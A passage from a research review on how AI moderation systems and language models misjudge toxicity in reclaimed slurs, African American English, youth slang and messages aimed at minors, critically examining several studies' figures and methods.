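A detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.27, so the scores in the first column are very poor. Simply stating who the author was helped only GPT-3.5. The examples helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 much more, but Mistral missed most of the harmful texts when given them. Information about the author had a clearer effect when the models were told that an outsider had written the text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 then both found 80% of the harmful texts, up from 64% and 54% respectively.

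Dorn and colleagues report that models did worst on 464 texts that clearly came from a group member, for example because they contained "us". No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these texts. However, the recall figures are consistent with only 15 of them being harmful, and F1 is almost bound to be low when so few are. GPT-3.5 appears to have flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this subset, a smaller share than in the whole collection, so it may have made some use of clues about who was speaking.

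These rates would be lower for ordinary posts, because the researchers picked tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. The collection therefore consists of tweets that one detector had already misclassified.

Newer systems also have trouble with reclaimed slurs, though the human labels are less certain than they may seem. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs used against their own communities. The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people.

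*Policy Over Purpose* tests four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems against these annotators' majority verdicts. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where almost every system scored below zero. But the annotators had also agreed least about that slur, and no model can reliably match a majority that might change with a different small group of annotators. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, a result that doesn't depend on such close verdicts, though its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

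Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3. The definitions may not account for all of the gains, because only the longer prompt included an instruction to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group.

### African American English and other dialects

Dialect can cause false alarms even when a message contains no slur. Researchers first documented this in classifiers trained on labelled tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that such classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the human labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect.

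Fine-tuned classifiers still show this bias. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in Standard American English.

Real messages in two dialects may also differ in subject matter. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided this by writing the same messages in both dialects. An invented example is "He's always working, and he isn't telling anybody anything" and "He always workin', and he ain't tellin' nobody nothin'." Törnberg gave 20 pairs to 19 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether each message was toxic and whether it expressed anger.

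Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and all 19 labeled them angry more often. The gaps averaged 9.1 percentage points for toxicity and 15.3 for anger. Because the content was the same, a fair detector should have shown no gap.

With only 20 pairs of messages, the size of the gap is uncertain, and repeating each question 50 times doesn't make up for the small sample. Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so the messages may contain more of them than people normally use. Still, nearly all the models, from nine companies in the United States, Europe and China, erred in the same direction. Törnberg concludes that switching models is unlikely to solve the problem.

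A small validation sample would probably miss it too. If 20 of 400 labelled messages were in African American English, a gap of 9.1 points would add about two flags, too few to distinguish from chance.

In the related task of emotion detection, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best models it tested falsely detected anger and disgust more often in texts with many features of African American English. A model that mistakes a dialect for anger may also label it rude, though nobody tested that step directly.

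Safety filters for image generators can be too strict or too lenient with dialect. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), one text filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 points more often than comparable prompts in Standard American English. OpenAI's moderation service instead caught slightly fewer toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

### An audit of five commercial services

Many platforms buy a ready-made moderation service instead of writing a prompt. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services between March and August 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows the results on two of the audit's four collections. HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate, and SBIC contains posts that often express hate through stereotypes.

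| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

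All five flagged a larger share of harmless posts on HateXplain and missed a larger share of hateful ones on SBIC. Where open insults are common, harmless posts probably contain many of the same words. Hate expressed through stereotypes may contain none of them. The same service can therefore flag too many harmless posts and also miss too many hateful ones, depending on how people write.

To find the causes of the errors, the researchers read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of each service's false alarms. Messages in dialect made up 1% to 7%, reclaimed slurs up to 10%, and replies that argued against hate 6% to 9%. These are shares of false alarms, so they don't show how often each service flags dialect or reclaimed slurs. In 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms, the researchers agreed with the service that the message was hateful.

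Most of the audit concerns the people a message mentions, not the person who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group named in a sentence, replacing a majority group with a minority. The word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Gay and Jewish users who write about their own lives will use these words more often than other people do, so their messages can be wrongly flagged more often.

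The results are for the services as they were in 2024, and their developers may have changed them since. The results also depend on the cut-offs, because some services ranked messages better than they classified them.

### Whether adolescents face the same errors

None of these studies measured errors on messages by minors. The same mechanism could affect minors if their harmless messages contained a feature more often than adults' did and the detector overreacted to that feature in their conversations.

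For "you", the second condition is uncertain. If 60% of adolescents' harmless messages and 40% of adults' contained the word, the difference that Yue and Vance measured on news comments would lead Haiku to flag about 3.4 percentage points more of the adolescents' harmless messages than of the adults'. The difference from the chatbot conversations would produce no gap. A group chat between classmates does not closely resemble either setting.

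The evidence on dialect applies more directly to adolescents. The models in Törnberg's test saw only the text, not the author's age, so an adolescent who writes in African American English would probably face a similar bias. This evidence provides little information about adolescents who write in other ways.

The meanings of youth slang change faster than those of an established dialect. *Policy Over Purpose* predicts that moderation systems will therefore fail on youth slang, but does not test this prediction. A model may read a friendly new expression as an insult or fail to recognise a new insult, so researchers need to measure even whether models flag too much or too little.

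## Messages written by minors: slang, missed meanings and false alarms

Young people's slang can cause a detector to raise false alarms or miss abuse. Suppose a 13-year-old writes to a teammate after a match, "You're actually sick for that, I'm dead." This is praise and laughter, but a detector that takes the words literally would flag an insult about someone's health and a mention of death. Now suppose someone in a class chat writes about a girl who has just asked another question, "Main character is talking again, skip the cutscene." A detector could miss the abuse because none of the words is rude, but everybody in the class understands that the message is telling the girl to shut up.

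If a detector gives the praise a higher toxicity score than the mockery, no cut-off will classify both messages correctly. Missed meanings and false alarms also need different tests. A collection of slang insults can't measure false alarms, because a detector could get a perfect score on it by flagging all slang. Most of the evidence on youth language concerns missed meanings.

### How well models explain young people's slang

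Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied the slang of Generation Alpha, the people born from 2010 to 2024. Mehta belongs to that generation and lists a middle school in California as her affiliation. The researchers collected 100 expressions, 42 from gaming platforms, 34 from social media and 24 from video platforms. They tested how well 24 young users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models could identify what each expression means, how its meaning changes with the context, and what harm it could do. The table shows the scores in per cent, sorted by safety.

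| Group | Meaning | Context | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young users aged 11 to 14 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The models understood the slang about as well as the adults did. Parents had particular trouble with new slang, scoring 31% on expressions less than three months old. Three of the four models beat both parents and moderators on context, and Claude also beat them on safety. If a platform passes doubtful messages from a model to an adult moderator, the moderator may understand them no better than the model did.

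Mehta and Giunchiglia also report how often the models recognised three types of risk. Direct risks are open attacks such as "NPC behavior", which compares someone to a computer-controlled character. Masked risks look innocent, like "is it acoustic", a pun on "autistic". Evolution-based risks are expressions that became harmful over time, such as "skibidi sigma".

| Type of risk | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
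|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| Masked | 48.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| Evolution-based | 41.5 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 32.3 |

The order is plausible, and it matches the trouble that language models have with implicit toxicity in adults' messages.

### What the test measured

The models explained isolated expressions in free text and never classified a message, so none of these figures is a recall or a false-positive rate. A model may fail to explain "skibidi" but still recognize that a message containing it is friendly, or it may explain "NPC" correctly but miss it when somebody uses it as an insult.

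The instruction also primed the models to look for danger. It described their task as testing the safety implications of young people's language and asked them to analyse each expression "for potential concerns". The last question then asked for harmful interpretations. A moderation prompt would normally leave open whether there is anything to find. This makes the low safety scores more striking, since the models missed many harmful uses even after a strong hint. But Mehta and Giunchiglia don't report how often a model raised a false alarm by inventing a danger for a harmless expression.

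The table probably overstates the gap between the young users and the other groups, because the groups did different tasks. The young users interpreted expressions with the help of platform screenshots. Parents filled in an online questionnaire, moderators worked on test cases that focused on borderline uses, and the models received only the expression.

The paper also judged the models' answers against young users' readings, so the 98% partly measures how well 11-to-14-year-olds agree with their own age group. This standard is sensible for meaning, because the people who use a word decide what it means, but it is less clearly right for safety. The paper lists "keep it lowkey" as a possible sign that an adult is grooming a child by asking for secrecy, and a 12-year-old may not be the best judge of whether that is happening.

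GPT-4's overall safety score of 38.4% is hard to reconcile with its scores for the three types of risk, which are 38.2% for evolution-based risks and 72.4% and 45.6% for the other two. The overall score could be that low only if almost all the expressions carried evolution-based risks, but the paper assigns only 43.4% of its data to that category. The other models' scores have the same problem. The ranking of the four models is also uncertain. Mehta and Giunchiglia report statistically significant differences between them, but a chi-square test that counts each of the 100 expressions once per model shows no significant differences for meaning, context or safety. Mehta and Giunchiglia may have counted several ratings of the same expression.

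The paper also states that expressions common in minority youth communities had a 23% higher false-positive rate, and that terms about identity and belonging had a 31% higher misclassification rate. These figures would be very important if they were reliable, but no table supports them, and they appear beside citations to other people's articles, one on arbitrary moderation decisions and one on LGBTQ voices online. The paper's own test could not have produced a false-positive rate for policy violations, since the models gave no verdicts. Anyone who wants to use the figures should first find out where they come from.

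The paper does not give exact versions for GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, and all four models are old by the standards of late 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with current models. Newer models have probably learned many of these 100 expressions, if only because people have written about them since.

### One phrase as praise and as mockery

"Let him cook" means roughly that someone is doing something impressive and others should not interrupt. Mehta and Giunchiglia give two examples from gaming chats. In the first, two players are watching a streamer who is very good at building. One says to let him cook, and the other predicts that he will win the whole tournament. In the second, a player scoffs at somebody who thinks he can beat him one on one. His friend replies with the same phrase and typed laughter, the player predicts a defeat, and the friend sends a row of skulls.

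The phrase is praise in one chat and mockery in the other. The reader can tell which it is from the previous remark, the laughter and the reaction afterwards, but not from the platform, because both chats are about games. The models in the test were asked only how the meaning might vary between gaming, social media and video platforms, so even a perfect answer would not show whether they could recognise the mockery in a real chat.

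Suppose 1,000 messages consist only of this phrase, and 50 of them are mocking. A detector that reads one message at a time has to give them all the same label. It can flag all 1,000 and raise 950 false alarms, or flag none and miss all 50 insults. Training on more slang would not help, because the detector can already recognize both meanings but lacks the surrounding conversation.

Showing the detector the earlier messages is the obvious remedy, but it may introduce new errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed less with human raters when it could see the news comment that each reply answered. The clues in a youth chat are also small and ambiguous. In another of Mehta and Giunchiglia's examples, "you ate that up" is sincere praise for someone's art, but mockery under a selfie, where it comes with "ig" ("I guess") and a skull emoji, and the person who posted the selfie deletes it. A skull often means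 that something was funny, like "I'm dead", so a detector that treated every skull as hostile would raise many false alarms.

### New words and training cut-offs

A language model learns what words mean from text written before its training cut-off. If a word first appears or gains a new meaning after that, the model has to guess the meaning from the rest of the message.

In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors handle such words in Chinese. They built a list of 974 terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful use. For example, "Android" can mean a person of low status, in contrast to people who own Apple phones. The terms are not specific to young people, though many come from gaming and other online communities. The list also includes sexual euphemisms, politically sensitive allusions and references to crime, so it covers more than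 toxicity.

Unlike Mehta and Giunchiglia, Cui and colleagues had the models classify whole sentences. Their test set has 490 harmful sentences with such terms and 134 harmless sentences with new words. They divided the terms by whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with a cut-off in October 2023, already recognized them. The table shows the percentage of harmful sentences that each detector caught.

| Detector | All terms | Known to Qwen2.5-7B | Unknown to Qwen2.5-7B |
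|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.5 | 81.1 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.5 |

On sentences without new words, every language model in the table was right about 92% to 93% of the time. A platform that tested GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash only on these sentences would find them equally good, although GPT-4o misses more than two fifths of the harmful sentences that contain new words.

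Cui and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to newer models' more recent knowledge, but size also matters. Qwen2.5-72B is from the same generation as Qwen2.5-7B but about ten times as large, and it caught 21 percentage points more of the sentences containing terms the smaller model did not know. The comparison may also favour Qwen3-Max, because it helped select the harmful terms and wrote the example sentences for them, which people then checked.

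False alarms were rare. Judging by the reported accuracy, GPT-4o flagged none of the 134 harmless sentences and Gemini 3 Flash flagged about four. This is some evidence that models don't flag a sentence just because it contains an unfamiliar word. But the harmless sentences may have been easy to classify, since Cui and colleagues describe making such examples from terms with a clearly friendly meaning, such as "yyds" ("forever the best"). Insults that teenagers trade for fun would be a harder test.

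One of their examples shows the effect of a training cut-off. A term that translates as "spring mountain philosophy" came from a televised gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme at the expense of a group. Qwen2.5-7B's training data ended four months earlier. The model made up a meaning for the term instead of treating it as unknown, and it misjudged the sentence.

### Looking up the meaning

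Retraining a large model every time slang changes would be far too expensive, but a model can look up unfamiliar terms instead. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick out possible new terms, search the web for them and judge the sentence using the results. They also trained a version that could not search, to measure how much the search contributed.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | All terms | Known terms | Unknown terms |
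|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Trained, no search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| Trained, with search | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

Most of the gain came from the training, which may have taught the model to allow for second meanings in innocent-looking terms. Searching added about nine points for unknown terms and only one for known terms, as one would expect if it mainly supplies missing meanings.

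Without search, the model sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. It correctly flagged a sentence containing "ice deep underground", which in Chinese sounds like a word for "mentally ill", but its explanation described the phrase as mocking emotionally distant people. Accuracy scores would not capture this error, but it could mislead a moderator who reads the explanation or cause a wrong verdict on another message.

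This test also favors web search, because Cui and colleagues kept a term only if a harmful meaning appeared on the first page of search results. A nickname that one class invented last week would not be online. Young people's group chats probably contain many such words, and only somebody in the group can explain them.

A platform could also put a glossary into the prompt. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) tests language models on slang from Reddit with two tasks. In the easier one, the model receives a message, one candidate term and its definition, and decides whether the writer used the term in its slang sense. In the harder one, it receives the message and the community's entire glossary, and has to find every term used as slang. The study concludes that the models struggled mainly to handle long inputs and follow the required output format, rather than to tell the senses apart.

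This suggests that a model given the right definition can often apply it, and that a program should pick out the few relevant glossary entries before it builds the prompt. But neither task involves deciding whether a message is toxic. A glossary would correctly list both praise and mockery as meanings of "let him cook", and the model would still have to decide which one the writer meant.

### Collections of young people's messages

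Researchers need real messages with reliable labels and known ages to measure either kind of error on young people's messages, but such collections are scarce. *Hateful Messages* (Fillies, Peikert and Paschke, 2023) presents one from Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. It contains 88,395 English messages sent between March 2021 and June 2022. Annotators classified 6.42% of them as hate speech, and 35,553 of the messages come from users who gave information about their age.

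The subtitle attributes the hate speech to adolescents, but the data support this only in part. Among the users who gave an age, nine were 14 to 17, nineteen were 18 to 25, and four were older. Their average age was under 20, though nobody could verify the stated ages. One user, who gave no age, wrote 38% of all messages and 44% of the hateful ones. A detector's score on this collection therefore depends heavily on how well it classifies that user's messages.

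The collection also has more hate speech than an ordinary chat. Fillies and colleagues looked for servers with problematic-sounding names, then chose a chat room partly because a keyword search found many derogatory terms there.

The labels also have limits. Five computer science students aged 21 to 58, four of them native speakers of German and one of Albanian, divided the messages among themselves and discussed only the unclear ones. They skipped 5,689 messages that they could not understand or categorize, for example because of emojis, which is slightly more than the 5,671 they labeled hateful. If many of the skipped messages contained slang or emoji code, the hardest messages have no usable label, and a detector tested on the rest would appear more accurate than it is.

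Fillies and colleagues also looked for the words most typical of hateful messages. They gave each word a score based on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would produce:

score(word) = PMI(word, hateful) − PMI(word, not hateful)

Each word's score is the logarithm of how many times more common it is in hateful messages than in the others. The four highest scores went to well-known slurs and insults, and the fifth highest to "kys", an abbreviation of "kill yourself". A detector limited to the older vocabulary would therefore recognise much of the hate in this chat room but could miss "kys".

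*Youth language and emerging slurs* (Fillies and Paschke, 2025), by two of the same researchers, presents a method for finding emerging hate terms and three test sets. One contains emerging terms, one contains established hate terms, and one checks for overfitting, which here would mean that a classifier has memorised particular examples and fails on others. Comparing results on the first two sets can show whether a detector is weak at detecting hate in general or misses only the emerging terms because it lacks young people's vocabulary.

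Fillies and Paschke used these sets to compare three research detectors and one commercial detector with a new measure, the Youth Language Bias Score. They report that adolescents' language affects how well the detectors perform. To address this, they fine-tuned a hate speech classifier on youth language, which they describe as the first of its kind.

The study concerns detectors based on BERT, so the size of its effects can't be carried over to general language models such as GPT or Claude. A general model is trained on far more text and may already recognise a slur that was absent from a small classifier's training data. The study also covers only slurs, and fine-tuning on a new slur would not enable a classifier to detect mockery like the invented remark about the main character, which contains no slur.

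Private messages may differ again from those in a public chat room. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) uses 80,053 Instagram direct messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18. The researchers had people label some of the conversations for harassment and built a detector on a language model. Because the participants are known to be minors, the data suit the question much better than the Discord messages do. But 26 people, some with risk factors for suicide, cannot represent adolescents in general. Without comparable messages from adults, the data also can't show whether a detector makes more errors on minors.

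### False alarms by the author's age

Language models may flag harmless messages by minors more often than those by adults, but hardly anyone has measured this. There seems to be no published false-positive rate by author age for any general language model, and no published test that gives a model the same message and changes only the author's stated age.

The reasons to expect more errors on adolescents' messages than on adults' are indirect. Adolescents may use more friendly insults, exaggerated threats and harmless swearing, and models may wrongly flag these as toxic, as they do with some messages that contain dialect or the word "you".

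The closest evidence is about Perspective API. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, collected the profiles of 3,000 Twitter users and had three crowd workers guess each user's age group from the name and description. They kept a guess if at least two workers agreed, then scored up to 3,200 of each user's recent tweets. The distribution of scores for users aged 13 to 18 differed significantly from that of every older group.

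With so many tweets, even a small difference between age groups can be statistically significant, and the test does not show which group scored higher. One person may also have written several thousand of the tweets, so they are not independent evidence. Above all, nobody labelled the tweets for toxicity, so if one age group scores higher, its members may write more toxic tweets, or Perspective may wrongly flag more of their harmless ones.

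Jiang and Vosoughi's examples make the second explanation credible. They found that most tweets with very high scores were short and contained harmless profanity. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants invaders scored 0.47. They argue that swearing varies with age, so a detector that scores swearing too high will treat age groups differently even without data on users' ages. These examples don't show whether a current language model would also score the spider web tweet too high. GPT-4 did flag some profanity that human raters found acceptable, but general models can use the rest of the sentence better than Perspective could in 2020.

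Researchers could also test whether a speaker's stated age changes how a model classifies a message, for example by presenting the same joke as the work of a 14-year-old and of a 40-year-old. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) runs this kind of test for ethnicity. It adds markers of five ethnicities to each of 3,000 sentences, once by stating the speaker's ethnicity and once by rewriting the sentence in a dialect, and checks whether this changes which sentences language models classify as hate speech.

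If the verdicts changed with the stated age, the model would be reacting to the age itself. Even if they didn't, minors could still face more false alarms, because the slang and swearing in their real messages would trigger them at any stated age. A full test therefore needs both this design and false-positive rates on real messages from each age group. The labels would also need care, because if adults assigned them, some apparent false alarms or misses could be the disagreements between generations that Li and colleagues describe.

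*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows that researchers who don't know writers' real ages can be badly misled if they let a language model guess them. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee had six models match the answers to the three combinations of age and gender, a task on which random guessing would be 33% accurate. In a separate test, the models estimated the ages without being given options. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as right if it was within three years or if the model's stated range included 17.

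| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult | 17-year-old's age right without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |

The three weakest models gave average confidence ratings of 73% to 88%, so a program could not have used those ratings to discard the bad guesses. Even Claude Fable 5, which was nearly perfect at matching, was usually wrong when it had to name an age itself.

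Lee chose the three answers because they contradict the stereotype, so the error rates don't show how often models misjudge teenagers' ages in general. A teenager's message full of current slang would probably be easier to identify. But if models mistake formal teenagers for adults, and perhaps joking adults for teenagers, a study of false alarms that relies on their labels will count too many casual writers as minors. The false-positive rate for minors would then partly reflect writing style rather than age.

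A platform that asks for a date of birth at registration has a better source for the user's age and could include it in the prompt. This might help a model read "I'm dead" as laughter, or it might make the model more protective and lead it to flag more messages. In the tests on reclaimed slurs, merely telling models who the author was improved the results for only one of the three models, so stating the user's age may not help.

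## Messages aimed at minors and the harms adult labels miss

A detector that matches adult labels perfectly will still miss a message that hurts a teenager if the adults who labelled it saw nothing wrong. For example, "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not" contains no rude words, and an adult may read it as a fair remark, but a young participant in Li and colleagues' study judged it toxic. The researchers use the term "youth-toxicity" for messages that young people find toxic and adults do not.

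### Collecting youth-toxicity

Li and colleagues recruited 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21. Only five were under 16, while 26 were 16 to 18 and 35 were 19 to 21. The study's "young people" were therefore mostly older teenagers and young adults.

The researchers collected messages in two ways, both using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Participants submitted messages they had received on platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and found toxic. Three of the researchers, all adults, removed those they also considered toxic, which left 1,794. Each participant also labelled 300 texts from two public collections, Ciron and COLD, that were non-toxic according to the collections' adult annotators. Participants judged 3,298 of these texts toxic, which brought the total to 5,092.

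Participants also rated how harmful each message was, calling 60% low-risk (uncomfortable but unlikely to cause harm) and 7% high-risk.

Some of this youth-toxicity may have little to do with age. If every participant labelled all 300 texts, they found about 17% toxic. Apparently only one participant saw each text, and no new group of adults labelled the same texts. Any two people disagree about some messages. In Yue and Vance's collection of news comments, a single rater flagged 6.5% of those the other raters had called harmless. The two collections are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but a group of adults would surely have flagged some of these texts too. Ciron's labels also concern irony, so its annotators may never have judged whether a text was harmless.

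### What young people judged toxic

Li and colleagues compared 3,588 toxic messages with 3,588 that both adults and young people had called harmless, to find out what distinguishes the toxic ones. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of a toxic label while the other features stay the same.

- **Age and gender.** Older and female participants were more likely to call a message toxic. The counts that Li and colleagues give for the public texts show how large these differences were. Participants aged 19 to 21 judged about 21% of their 300 texts toxic, compared with 12% for those aged 16 to 18 and 13% for the five youngest. The gap between women and men was only about one percentage point.
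- **Sender.** Participants were less likely to call a message toxic if it came from a friend, partner or relative than if it came from a stranger. When they did find such a message toxic, they tended to rate it as more harmful, especially if it came from their family.
- **Length.** Shorter messages were more likely to be toxic.
- **Wording.** Messages with "you", "he" or "she" were more likely to be toxic, and messages with "I" less likely. Words about anger, sex, the body and family also raised the odds, while words about food lowered them.

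The paper reports that messages from friends looked less toxic than messages from strangers, but its data should have produced the opposite result. According to the paper, all the harmless messages came from the public collections, and the researchers counted every text from those collections as coming from a stranger. Every message from a friend or relative in the comparison was therefore toxic. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Young people may still be more tolerant of people they know, as an earlier study cited in the paper also found. The harm ratings avoid this problem because they compare toxic messages only with each other.

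The results for length and wording are uncertain for a similar reason. Participants had received many of the toxic messages themselves, while all the harmless ones came from public collections. Private messages are often short and address someone directly, so these features may partly reflect where a message came from.

Language models wrongly flag many news comments that contain the word "you". If the effect of "you" is real, flagging comments with this word might cause fewer errors when the reader is young.

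### Accuracy by prompt

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The simplest prompt gave Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked whether the message was toxic. Another prompt added that the recipient was aged 13 to 21 and asked whether the message was toxic for this age group. The most detailed prompt gave the recipient's age, gender and relationship to the sender. It also told the model that young people's judgments depend on these details and on the message's length and wording.

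The researchers then added labelled examples to the detailed prompt or fine-tuned the models with it. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Plain prompt | Young reader named | Reader and sender described | Described, with examples | Described, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 70.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6 | not stated | 59.9 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
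| Qwen2.5 | 54.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 49.5 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 63.2 |

These figures mean little without the share of test messages that were toxic. The paper doesn't state it, but the results for MetaHateBERT, one of the small fine-tuned classifiers in the test, reveal it. Its recall was 0.990 and its precision 0.567. If *p* is the toxic share, *R* recall and *P* precision, the detector catches *Rp* of all messages correctly and wrongly flags *Rp*(1 − *P*) ÷ *P*. Its accuracy is therefore

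1 − *p* + *Rp* − *Rp*(1 − *P*) ÷ *P*

MetaHateBERT's accuracy was 0.566, which gives a *p* of about 0.57. The other small classifiers for which the paper reports precision and recall give nearly the same value.

Labeling every message toxic would be right 57% of the time. With the plain prompt, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 did worse, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well, and even GLM-4 was only seven points better. MetaHateBERT flagged almost everything, yet it had the highest F1 among the small classifiers, at 0.72.

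The other small classifiers were 57% to 61% accurate, although Li and colleagues had fine-tuned them on the new data. HateBERT and MetaHateBERT were at a disadvantage because their earlier training on abusive language was in English. Perspective API was 44% accurate with a cut-off of 0.7, about what it would have scored by flagging nothing.

### What naming a young reader changes

Mentioning a young reader in the prompt raised accuracy by 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points for the four models with a stated figure. Describing both the reader and the sender raised it by 0.9 to 11.8 points over the plain prompt. GLM-4, the most accurate model with the plain prompt, gained the least.

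More than half of the messages in this test were toxic, so a model could improve either by understanding young readers better or by flagging more messages. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates for each prompt, which would distinguish these explanations. But Li and colleagues report that the added details made models stricter, so they flagged harmless jokes and opinions and exaggerated how harmful a message was.

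The exaggeration appeared when the models rated toxic messages as low, medium or high risk. Describing the reader and sender lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy from 27.4% to 19.2% and GLM-4's from 32.3% to 30.2%. GPT-4o improved slightly, from 55.4% to 57.0%, but calling every message low risk would have been about 59% accurate.

Labelled examples raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, but lowered it by 3.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.0 points for Llama-3.1. Fine-tuning helped GLM-4 most, raising its accuracy from 64.4% to 73.2%, but made DeepSeek-R1 worse.

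GLM-4's 73.2% may be too high. If all the harmless messages in the training and test data also had "stranger" as the sender, a fine-tuned model could learn to label every message from any other sender "toxic". This would catch the messages from friends, relatives and other non-strangers, which make up 16% of the whole youth-toxicity collection, but it wouldn't work on a real platform, where friends also send harmless messages.

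None of these models is current, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer ones. A related experiment suggests that newer models may still overlook a user's young age unless the request contains an alarming word. For *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager, then asked for either film and television recommendations or help with things like e-cigarettes and dating apps. Another language model judged whether each answer was suitable for a teenager. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the 43 obviously risky requests, but 80% of its answers to the 75 recommendation requests were unsuitable, often because it suggested films or series rated for adults. The gap between the two rates was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

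Adding the word "explicit" or "naughty" to the requests for recommendations made unsuitable answers less common for five of the six models, mostly because they refused more often. For the sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, unsuitable answers became 57 to 60 percentage points more common. Asking for an "explicit" film is a different request, so the models weren't reacting only to the word. Misra and colleagues also tested how models answer requests rather than how they judge messages. But if models use information about the reader mainly when a risky word appears, telling them that the reader is young may do little to change how they judge messages without one.

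### Missed sarcasm and false alarms on venting

Li and colleagues read through GPT-4o's errors. Most of the toxic messages it missed were short and expressed criticism or sarcasm indirectly, like the remark about hard work. Most of its false alarms were jokes, opinions or expressions of emotion. For example, it flagged someone venting about having crawled around in the shadows for a long time. It also flagged the opinion that "so-called feminists" put many women off women's rights, though many raters might call that toxic too.

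Flagging more messages would catch more of the indirect criticism but also more of the venting. The paper doesn't include counts for each kind of error, so it is unclear which is the bigger problem.

GPT-4o also had trouble naming the kind of toxicity. With the plain prompt, it labeled 33% of the toxic messages correctly, whereas labeling them all "offensive language" would have been correct for about 52%. It identified one of about 31 harassment messages, a recall of 3%. A platform that sends harassment to a special team could not rely on such labels.

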